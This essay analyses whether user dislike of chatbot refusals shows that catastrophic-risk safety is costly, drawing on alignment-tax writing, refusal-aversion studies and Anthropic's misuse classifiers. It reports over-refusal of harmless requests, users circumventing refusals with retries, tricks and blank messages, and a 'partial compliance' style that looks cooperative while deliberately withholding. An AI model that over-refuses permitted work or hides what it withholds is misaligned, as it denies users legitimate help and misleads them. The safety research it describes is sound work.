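# Does backlash against chatbot refusals show that catastrophic-risk safety is costly?

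## Content rules, catastrophic-risk safety work and the argument that links them

AI companies restrict what their chatbots will do and, for different reasons, test and guard the models behind them. If a chatbot refuses to write a scene in which one character beats another to death, the novelist who asked for it notices at once, can post the reply online, and can try the same request on a rival product a minute later. But if the company's biologists spend several weeks before a release testing whether a new model could help someone with modest training make a weapon, customers don't see that work. If the tests delay the release, some customers may complain about the wait, but few will know the cause.

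People call both content rules and catastrophic-risk work "safety", and a common argument links the two. The argument is that users hate refusals, so safety is bad for business, so the companies that take catastrophic risk seriously will lose to the ones that don't.

### The terms

Content rules are a company's limits on what its chatbot will say about matters such as sex, violence, insults, politics or copyrighted material. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as the novelist's.

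Catastrophic-risk safety work aims to prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI and loss of human control over it. It includes security (mainly preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system), evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities), interpretability (research into what happens inside a model), safeguards against misuse, and delayed release.

Content rules and catastrophic-risk safety overlap in safeguards against misuse. A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and blocks or reroutes them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the safeguards in one of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models. A probe reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious on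 for a further check. If an exchange looks like a cybersecurity risk, an older model answers it. Switching to a weaker model instead of refusing is called a fallback. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to an earlier model's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives. To the user, a false positive may feel just like an over-refusal under a content rule.

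A company can also limit the release of the model itself, by giving it to selected users first or blocking some of its abilities. Anthropic did both in 2026. At first it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos-level model and let only a handful of organizations use it. Less than three months later it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, except that it does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's output) and gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI.

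A safety cost is the money, computing power, staff time, calendar time or usefulness that a developer gives up for a safety measure. The competitive cost is whatever part of this causes the developer to lose customers, revenue or technical lead to rivals. A developer is racing when it cuts safety or moves faster because it expects rivals to do the same.

### The alignment tax

Older texts call the safety cost an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". The earliest use in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano had in mind a choice between an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and one that is more competent. The tax is what the owner gives up by choosing the first. Yudkowsky had described the cost as extra time in a 2017 essay, *Aligning an AGI adds significant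 development time*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page includes developer time, extra computing power and lost performance in the tax. The word "tax" is therefore slightly unfortunate, since money may be the smallest part. At one extreme, the page explains, there is no tax and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, the tax is so high that the aligned system is useless, and the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

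Christiano cared about the size of the tax because people who accept it can lose influence to people who don't. A commenter in the forum thread *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk* quotes Christiano as writing, "You can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques". Christiano's essay on Arbital, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, gives the reasoning. It defines a system as efficient if it does its job as cheaply and as well as anything else that existing technology allows, and as safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want. If unsafe systems are more efficient, the resources invested in them compound faster, and influence shifts towards the people who use them. In today's world, a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply that group's relative influence by somewhere between 30 and 1,000 per decade. Christiano thought that society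 had a good chance of coping with an efficiency gap of 10 percent, through informal cooperation among researchers or modest regulation, but that it probably could not cope with a tenfold gap. On this account, the size of the gap matters far more than whether one exists.

Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), which is still the usual reference.

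A *performance tax* is the ability a model loses when it is aligned, measured as the drop in its score on some task. Leike's example is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, until OpenAI mixed some of the original training text back in and recovered most of the loss. Leike prefers to measure the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs to reach the old score. A model that must write two answers every time and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. Leike also calculates a tax of 40 percent for a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest. The correct figure is 30 percent, as a comment under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* shows, because the model uses 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original computing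 power.

A *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that expense does not depend on model size, so it is a smaller share of a larger model's development cost.

A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. OpenAI took about nine months to go from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations for GPT-3, and about three months once it could reuse its code and data. Leike did not expect that saving to last, because more capable models will eventually need new methods. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* divides the subject in nearly the same way, into performance, cost and date.

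An unnecessary refusal is a performance tax in Leike's scheme, because the model does worse on that request than it could have. But alignment work can also make a product better. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and human raters on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike calls this a negative tax, but notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might increase the tax.

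Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a mathematical version of the argument. The paper treats a model's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space, where one direction, v\*, represents safety and a set of other directions, C, represents the model's abilities. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the projection of v\* onto C, a number between 0 and 1. If training can move the state by at most a distance B, the largest gain in safety without reducing ability is B√(1 − τ). That is all of B at τ = 0, about 71 percent of B at τ = 0.5, and zero at τ = 1. The result depends on what v\* represents. Young models safety as a single direction, and the evidence offered for this is that refusal takes up roughly one direction inside language models, so refusal becomes the standard example of safety. The theory does not cover measures such as locking a server room or running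 a month of tests, because these have no direction in the model's internal space.

### The argument in steps

Leike's post also contains a compact example of the reasoning that people now apply to chatbots. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures, and more people took them up. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other respects. Written out in full, the general argument goes like this:

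1. Users punish refusals. *(Needs testing.)*
2. Refusals are safety. *(Needs testing.)*
3. So safety loses customers. *(Follows from 1 and 2, on one reading of 2.)*
4. So careful developers fall behind. *(Needs testing.)*
5. So developers will race. *(Needs testing.)*

Step 1 is a claim about user behaviour, such as cancelling a subscription, but some studies of user reactions measure complaints instead.

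The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is ambiguous. It could mean that some refusals help to prevent catastrophe. That is true, because a classifier that blocks a request for help with a nerve agent produces a refusal and is also catastrophic-risk safety work. But it only follows that some safety measures annoy some customers. For step 3 to cover security or evaluations, step 2 has to mean that safety work in general affects users the way a refusal does, or at least that its cost to the developer rises and falls with the cost of refusals. That is a far stronger claim, and it looks doubtful, since guarding a data centre, for example, does not involve refusing users' requests.

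Step 4 depends on the size of the safety tax. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through its programming interface can easily switch suppliers. Christiano thought that society could probably handle a gap of 10 percent. Leike was considering a single company competing against less careful rivals with no common standard to protect it, while Christiano allowed for regulation and cooperation that would reduce that pressure. Step 4 also assumes that a developer that loses customers will lose its technical lead. A developer might lose some chat subscribers over its content rules and still build the strongest model, if its money comes mostly from investors or from businesses with other needs. *Safety tax functions* examines how the tax may also change as models become more capable.

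Step 5 adds a claim about motives. A company that loses customers over refusals has other ways to respond. It can refuse less, look for cheaper safeguards, or press for rules that bind its rivals. Racing may also happen without steps 1 to 4. Krueger (2023) argues in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that safety is expensive and also a common good, so no single developer has enough reason to invest in reducing the risk of human extinction. That argument doesn't mention refusals, and it would hold even if users liked them. If step 2 fails, the concern about racing therefore remains, but it loses one popular piece of evidence.

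### Who notices what

Whether step 2 holds in its strong sense depends on the measure. The table below lists the kinds of cost to expect from each measure based on how it works. It does not include measurements of their size.

| Measure | Who notices it | Money or computing power | Staff time | Calendar time | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules | Anyone whose request the chatbot declines | Little | Some, to write the rules and train the model on them | Little | Lower on declined requests |
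| Misuse classifiers | Mainly people with harmless work near the blocked topics, such as biologists and security engineers | Yes, since the check runs on every request | Yes | Some, if the release waits for them | Lower after a false positive |
| Data retention | Business customers whose contracts forbid storing their data | Some, for storage and analysis | Some, for reviewing flagged material | Little | Lower for firms with sensitive data |
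| Security | The developer's own staff | Yes | Yes, including slower daily work | Some | Unchanged |
| Evaluations | Staff and outside testers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if testing must finish before release | Unchanged |
| Interpretability | Researchers | Yes | Yes | Only if the release waits for the results | Unchanged |
| Delayed or limited release | Customers who are waiting, investors and rivals | Forgone revenue | Little | Yes | Lower until full release |

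Customers can object to a catastrophic-risk measure even when it involves no refusals. From June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' storage of all inputs to and outputs from its Mythos-class models, under a policy set out in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. People on ordinary consumer plans noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but the rule affected organizations that had arranged for the company to keep nothing. They objected, and by September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. These were corporate buyers worried about confidential data, and online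 complaints about a prudish chatbot would not have predicted their objections.

Another reason delays are hard to interpret is that customers can see that a model is late but not why. The cause could be safety tests, a shortage of chips or an ordinary bug.

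## What user reactions to refusals measure

The argument linking refusals to racing starts from the claim that users punish refusals. A user who dislikes a refusal can give the reply a bad rating, close the chat, take the same request to a rival's chatbot or cancel a subscription. The developer loses little unless a fair number of users leave. Researchers have plenty of data on ratings and some on closed chats, but very little on cancellations.

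### Votes between two answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two AI models side by side, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each a single exchange. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to label the rest. The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88 percent of the answers held back for testing.

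The classification separates ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical refusals, such as being unable to look up today's gold price. The model makes an ethical refusal for reasons of safety, law or propriety, and a technical one because it lacks the ability or the information. Some answers include an ethical or technical caveat but still attempt the task.

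| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals do even worse when the other model gives an ordinary answer, winning 4 percent of the time compared with 13 percent for technical refusals. The gap remains after Pasch adjusts for which models were competing, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt. With those adjustments, an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21. People seem to mind ethical refusals more than technical ones. They are much more forgiving of a model that expresses disapproval but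 still answers.

OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags prompts about things like violence, hate or crime, flagged only 30 percent of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. The others included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters were a little more tolerant of refusals on flagged prompts, where refusals won 11 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent on unflagged ones. The filter is an imperfect guide to harm, but most of the penalty for refusing probably comes from content rules and over-refusal.

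None of the categories Pasch reports is specifically about mass-casualty weapons. The nearest is illegal activity, with 443 prompts, where refusals won 15 percent, lost 34 percent and tied 51 percent. These figures may reflect a copying error, because the paper gives identical rates for illegal and violent illegal prompts, and again for sexual and violent prompts, although the groups differ in size.

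A vote in the Arena also differs from an ordinary customer's decision, because the voter can see another model's answer beside the refusal. Someone using one chatbot sees only the refusal and has to guess whether a rival would have done better. Voting is free and commits the voter to nothing. Pasch points out that Arena visitors are self-selected and may not resemble users in general. The paper first appeared in January 2025, so the voters were judging models from 2024 or earlier.

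### How much depends on the wording

Part of the penalty comes from how a model refuses, which a developer can change without relaxing any rule. Among the ethical refusals Pasch studied, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the wording directly. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and each person rated eight replies, 3,840 in all. Participants read a request together with a motive that they were to imagine having. For a request for classic jokes, the motive might be to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find material for offending people. The chatbot's pre-written reply then took one of five forms:

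- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a refusal that offered something related;
- partial compliance, meaning general information on the topic with no usable specifics and no mention of refusing;
- a full answer.

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for helpfulness, frustration and whether they would use the model again, among other measures. They liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, and flat refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal on every positive scale. The assigned motive made almost no difference to ratings, and the best predictor of a good rating was whether the reply matched the participant's expectations.

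The question about using the model again comes closest to measuring lost customers, but it records only what someone playing a role says they intend to do, right after reading a single reply. The most successful strategy was partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues define as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague. Uncomfortably, some of the improvement may come from users not realising that the model has held anything back.

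Models rarely refuse in this way. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17 percent of the time and partially 4 percent of the time. Most of the refusals were explicit, and most models justified them by calling the request itself wrong rather than citing a company rule. The study examined only the models' wording, not users' reactions. Still, because the form of refusal that people mind least was rare, some of the annoyance is presumably avoidable.

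How often a model refuses might also matter. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that tested this. Each of 599 participants read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with pre-written answers. One group saw nine correct answers and nine wrong ones. In the other groups, either two or four of the replies were refusals, with or without a reason.

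In these refusals, the chatbot said it could not answer and, when it gave a reason, said it had found too little or conflicting information. They correspond to Pasch's technical refusals and are meant to stop a model from guessing, so they are not safety refusals. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about content rules and hardly any about misuse safeguards.

Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5. An explanation raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare. When refusals were frequent, it raised the rating only to 1.4, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A developer that trained its model purely on user satisfaction would therefore teach it to give wrong answers rather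 than refuse.

At the end, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. The five groups' ratings did not differ significantly. People disliked each refusal but thought about as well of the chatbot that refused as of the one that never did. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points out of 5 higher.

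This is useful evidence that people can be annoyed by a reply without thinking less of the product, but it has weaknesses. Every group received as many wrong answers as right ones, so even the chatbot that never refused was a poor product, and a refusal often replaced a wrong answer. Sessions were also short, typically about 17 minutes. Arena voters disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, so a safety refusal might have lowered the overall rating more.

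### Whether people keep talking

Votes and ratings record users' opinions of refusals. *RAW* ("refusal aversion in the wild"; Kireyev, 2026) used logs of real conversations with 15 models to study what users did after a refusal.

Comparing the number of messages sent by users who were refused and users who got an answer overstates the effect of refusals, because refusals fall mostly on risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For Koala-13b, a small open model, this comparison suggests that a refusal cuts the chance of another message by 21 percentage points. Adjusting for the content of the prompts reduces the figure to about 3 points.

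Kireyev's solution relies on the randomness in how chatbots write. A model chooses each word partly by chance, so it can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. In the logs of one version of GPT-4 Turbo, ten conversations open with the same request for an episode, based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Since the requests were identical, users were in effect randomly assigned a refusal or an answer, which makes the logs a natural experiment.

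To use prompts that are similar but not identical, Kireyev records three things about each conversation. T is 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal and 0 if it wasn't, as judged by another language model. Y is 1 if the user then sent another message and 0 if not. X describes the prompt, using 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and one score for how risky it looks. The analysis leaves out prompts with almost no sign of risk. The quantity of interest is

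τ = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | T = 1)

Here Y₁ indicates whether a user would send another message after a refusal, Y₀ indicates whether the same user would send one after an answer, and E means the average. The condition T = 1 limits the average to conversations in which the model refused. So τ is the change that refusals caused in the chance of another message in those conversations. If τ is −0.10, then for every 100 users who were refused, ten fewer sent another message than would have after an answer.

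Nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ for one person, so the missing half has to come from prediction. One predictor, m₀(X), estimates the chance that a user who got an answer to prompt X would continue. Another, e(X), estimates the chance that the model would refuse X. With p as the share of conversations that met a refusal, each conversation contributes one number:

- after a refusal: (Y − m₀(X)) / p
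- after an answer: −(Y − m₀(X)) × e(X) / ((1 − e(X)) × p)

The estimate of τ is the average of these numbers over all conversations. The first formula measures how far a refused user's outcome fell below the outcome predicted if the model had answered. The second corrects the predictor's errors for users who got answers, giving the most weight to prompts that the model usually refuses, because these most resemble the refused ones.

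One of the refused *Encanto* users had a predicted 29.3 percent chance of continuing after an answer, and left. With p at 0.163, that conversation contributes −0.293 / 0.163, or about −1.80. The user who got the episode had a predicted 37.1 percent chance of continuing and also left, contributing +2.24. The average over all 36,410 conversations with that model is −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

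Some models appear in two sets of logs, so there are 19 cases in all, 13 of which had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the chance that the user sends another message.

| Model | Date of conversations | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | Apr–Jun 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 version) | Nov 2023–Mar 2024 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
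| Vicuna-33b | Apr–Aug 2023 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 version) | Jan–May 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary traffic | Aug–Oct 2024 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | Apr–Aug 2023 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, extra risky prompts | Aug–Nov 2024 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, extra risky prompts | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
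| Koala-13b | Apr–Aug 2023 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary traffic | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Apr–Jul 2025 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | Apr–Aug 2023 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Jun 2023–Feb 2024 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven cases the whole interval lies below zero, with losses from 2.9 to 17.4 points. All of these except Vicuna-13b remain clear when a different classifier decides which replies count as refusals. The other six cases show no clear effect, but for different reasons. The GPT-4.1-mini estimate is precise and very close to zero, so its refusals made almost no difference to whether people carried on. The GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from a 6-point loss to a 22-point gain.

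The estimate shrinks across the three GPT-4 versions and is nearly zero for the newest model, but this is doubtful evidence of a trend over time.

The users changed along with the models. The two GPT-4o samples cover nearly the same months, but the refusal penalty was 7.6 points in one and 2.9 in the other. The GPT-4.1-mini logs come from only 1,017 users, and 96 percent of the conversations are from users who appear more than once.

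Another message can also be a sign of dissatisfaction. Of the users who sent one after a refusal, 58 percent were retrying the same request and a further 20 percent were trying tricks to get around the refusal. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41 percent of the follow-up messages were blank, and a blank message often made the model produce what it had just refused. Kireyev therefore regards the negative estimates as a lower bound on the loss of satisfied use. But users normally stop after one reply even when the model answers. Only about 36 to 41 percent sent another message after the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered their request.

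The method assumes that refusals are random among prompts with the same content and risk score. Logs can't prove this assumption. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal. A weaker factor could overturn the other seven.

The users and models in the logs limit the findings more. Both sets of logs come from free research sites, which attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products. The newest model in the logs dates from April 2025, more than a year before the complaints about Claude Fable 5.

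### From ended conversations to lost customers

To illustrate how much activity a developer might lose, suppose a chatbot refuses 2 percent of conversations and each refusal lowers the chance of another message by 10 percentage points. Refusals would then end 0.2 percent of all conversations early (0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002), or 2,000 in every million. With the smallest and largest clear estimates in the table, the figure would be 0.06 and 0.35 percent, respectively.

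The counts for GPT-4o in ordinary traffic give a similar result. The model refused 540 risky prompts in 14,848 conversations. If each refusal raised the chance that the conversation was cut short by 7.6 percentage points, refusals cut short about 41 conversations, or 0.28 percent of the total.

A 2 percent refusal rate can seem much higher to users. Someone who starts 50 conversations a month, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a refusal, has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. Most users like this could truthfully complain about refusals that month, even though only about one conversation in 50 included one. Real refusals are less evenly spread. Someone whose work lies close to a forbidden topic may get them every day, and the average rate doesn't show why that person might leave.

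Pasch counted votes, Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues collected ratings, and Kireyev counted next messages. None of them recorded cancellations, switches to a rival or revenue. Users who end a conversation early may still keep their accounts, and Kireyev says the method does not measure account-level losses.

To connect the two, Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues, in which a single failure to make progress came before about 45 percent of long-term abandonments. That figure is the share of departures that followed a failure. A developer needs to know the share of users who leave after a failure, which could be tiny. If nearly every user eventually encounters a failure, nearly every departure will follow one.

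Users can also take a refused request to another chatbot without abandoning the first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which chatbots they used, 82 percent used two or more. If such a user comes back for the next request, the first company has lost a conversation but kept the subscription.

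The survey offers some support for the view that refusals drive people away. Content filtering was one of the two most common frustrations, along with made-up facts, and users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, tended to choose it for its content policy. But only six respondents had switched to Grok as their main chatbot, compared with 14 to Claude and 21 to Gemini. Awan and colleagues asked which product people had switched from, but not whether a refusal had prompted the move. The sample also came largely from technology forums, so the results can't settle the question for the general public.

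Interviews give a better sense of how a refusal feels to someone who relies on a chatbot. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who used chatbots for emotional support described anger, shame and a sense of betrayal when the model refused to continue. One said it felt like losing a friend, but later thought ChatGPT had been right to suggest professional help. A small set of interviews can't show how common these reactions are.

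Account-level data on payments for AI services exist, but they don't record refusals. Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao examined card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They found that 2.9 percent of consumers in the baseline data were paying for at least one of these services in April 2026, and that paying customers often switch or cancel (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). The biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year, according to Lisa (2026) in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*.

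Customers can and do leave, so refusals plausibly drive some of them away. But this turnover also makes the effect of refusals hard to detect. If half of all subscribers leave within a year at a steady rate, between 5 and 6 percent leave each month, and any who leave over refusals are mixed in with those who leave over price, new models or lost interest. Card records show when someone stopped paying, but not what happened in their last conversation.

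Users sometimes leave a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its replies. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls jumped by more than 295 percent in March 2026, after a deal with the US government. Attributing that month's departures to overly cautious answers would have been badly wrong.

A developer could measure how refusals affect subscriptions by linking its conversation logs to its billing records. It could then compare cancellations over the following months between users who were refused and users who got an answer to a nearly identical prompt. This is harder than counting next messages, because the two groups' later conversations diverge and each user may meet further refusals. A randomised trial would be cleaner, but Kireyev notes that it would mean deliberately answering some of the risky requests that the refusal policy would normally block. That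 objection is much weaker for requests the developer already believes are harmless, so a company could at least measure how many subscriptions it loses to over-refusal.

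## Misuse safeguards that customers notice: the case of Claude Fable 5

Few if any of the refusals behind those votes, ratings and next messages clearly concerned mass-casualty weapons. Misuse classifiers make it harder to separate refusals from catastrophic-risk work, because they are meant to prevent catastrophe and they do turn customers away. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with an unusually broad set of these classifiers and a rule that it would store business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks. The classifiers gave customers something close to a refusal. The storage rule declined no requests, but there is better evidence that it lost Anthropic business than that the classifiers did.

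### How a misuse classifier works

A misuse classifier scores each exchange for how likely it is to be dangerous. If the score stays below a threshold, the customer gets the answer and never learns that a check took place. If it crosses the threshold, the developer's software either stops the answer or hands the request to a weaker model.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic built such a system. The team began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what is forbidden and what is permitted. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for the rules, and the team trained its classifiers on these examples and a large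 pool of harmless text. The permitted list helps to keep refusals down, because without it a classifier could easily learn to treat chemistry itself as suspicious.

One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer. The second updated its score after every token (a word or part of a word), so users could watch the answer appear as usual and the software could cut it off midway. But every token was another chance for the score to cross the threshold, so one misleading phrase could end a long, harmless answer.

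A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. In biology and computer security, no threshold can eliminate both missed attacks and blocked harmless requests, because dangerous and harmless requests often get similar scores. A vaccine researcher and an attacker, for example, may ask for the same thing.

Anthropic's researchers tend to set the threshold by deciding how many refusals they will accept. In the follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and then measured how well the classifiers resisted attack. The refusal rate is therefore partly a choice. A developer with a low rate may have an excellent classifier or may have accepted more missed attacks, and nobody can tell which without also seeing the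 rate of missed attacks.

### What the classifiers cost in refusals and computing

The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested was very hard to get past, but it refused far too much. Their improved version refused more than 95 percent of attack attempts it had not seen in training, while the same model without classifiers refused 14 percent. The improved classifiers increased refusals on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude.ai site by 0.38 percentage points, or about four extra refusals in every thousand requests, and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Users noticed the extra refusals, but Anthropic paid for the extra computing, which is a serious safety cost for a company whose main expense is computing.

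Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. The new classifier gave better protection but needed 50 percent more computing than the older pair, so they then looked for a way to avoid running it on every exchange.

Their solution starts from numbers that the main model has already computed. While it writes, a language model produces thousands of internal values, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

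p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the calculation takes about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

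The probe takes little computing, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a developer that blocked everything the probe flagged would have annoyed scientists in particular. In the final system, a flag from the probe only sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from a small Claude model. The software then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses only if the combined score is too high. The developer can set the probe's threshold low because a mistaken flag uses only a little more computing and does not by itself cause a refusal. The combination also works better than either part alone, since the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

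In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent, or one request in 2,000. Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe sent on would have ended in a refusal.

The table compares the four designs. Computing use is scaled so that the older pair of classifiers equals 100, and the last column shows how many serious weaknesses paid testers found per thousand attempts.

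| Design | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for requests, one for answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier on everything, larger one on flagged exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe on everything, classifier on flagged exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

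Simple arithmetic explains most of the last saving. In the third design, the small classifier reads everything and uses about a third as much compute as the larger one, which reads about 10 percent of traffic. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. In the fourth design, the probe uses almost no compute and the classifier reads 5.5 percent of traffic, for a total of 0.055. That is about an eightfold saving, which matches the measured drop from 27.8 to 3.5. If 100 in the table corresponds to the 23.7 percent that Sharma and colleagues measured, then 3.5 corresponds to less than 1 percent of the compute needed to run the model. This conversion is rough because the models differ.

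Most of the fall in refusals probably came from something other than the probe, such as better training or a different threshold. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of the 2025 paper, but when they rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The probe system even refused slightly more than the two designs before it. On these figures, two-stage checking has nearly eliminated the extra computing without weakening protection or raising refusals much.

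All of these rates apply to a narrow set of topics, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that covered much more, and it listed three areas they covered. When the classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered it instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time.

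In cybersecurity, the classifiers covered writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and offensive work, broadly defined. Anthropic's reason was that models of this class make attacks much easier and cheaper, and criminals have a financial motive to keep trying.

Opus 4.8 took over most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough. It had begun to worry about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, and the models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models with no specific training for the task outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

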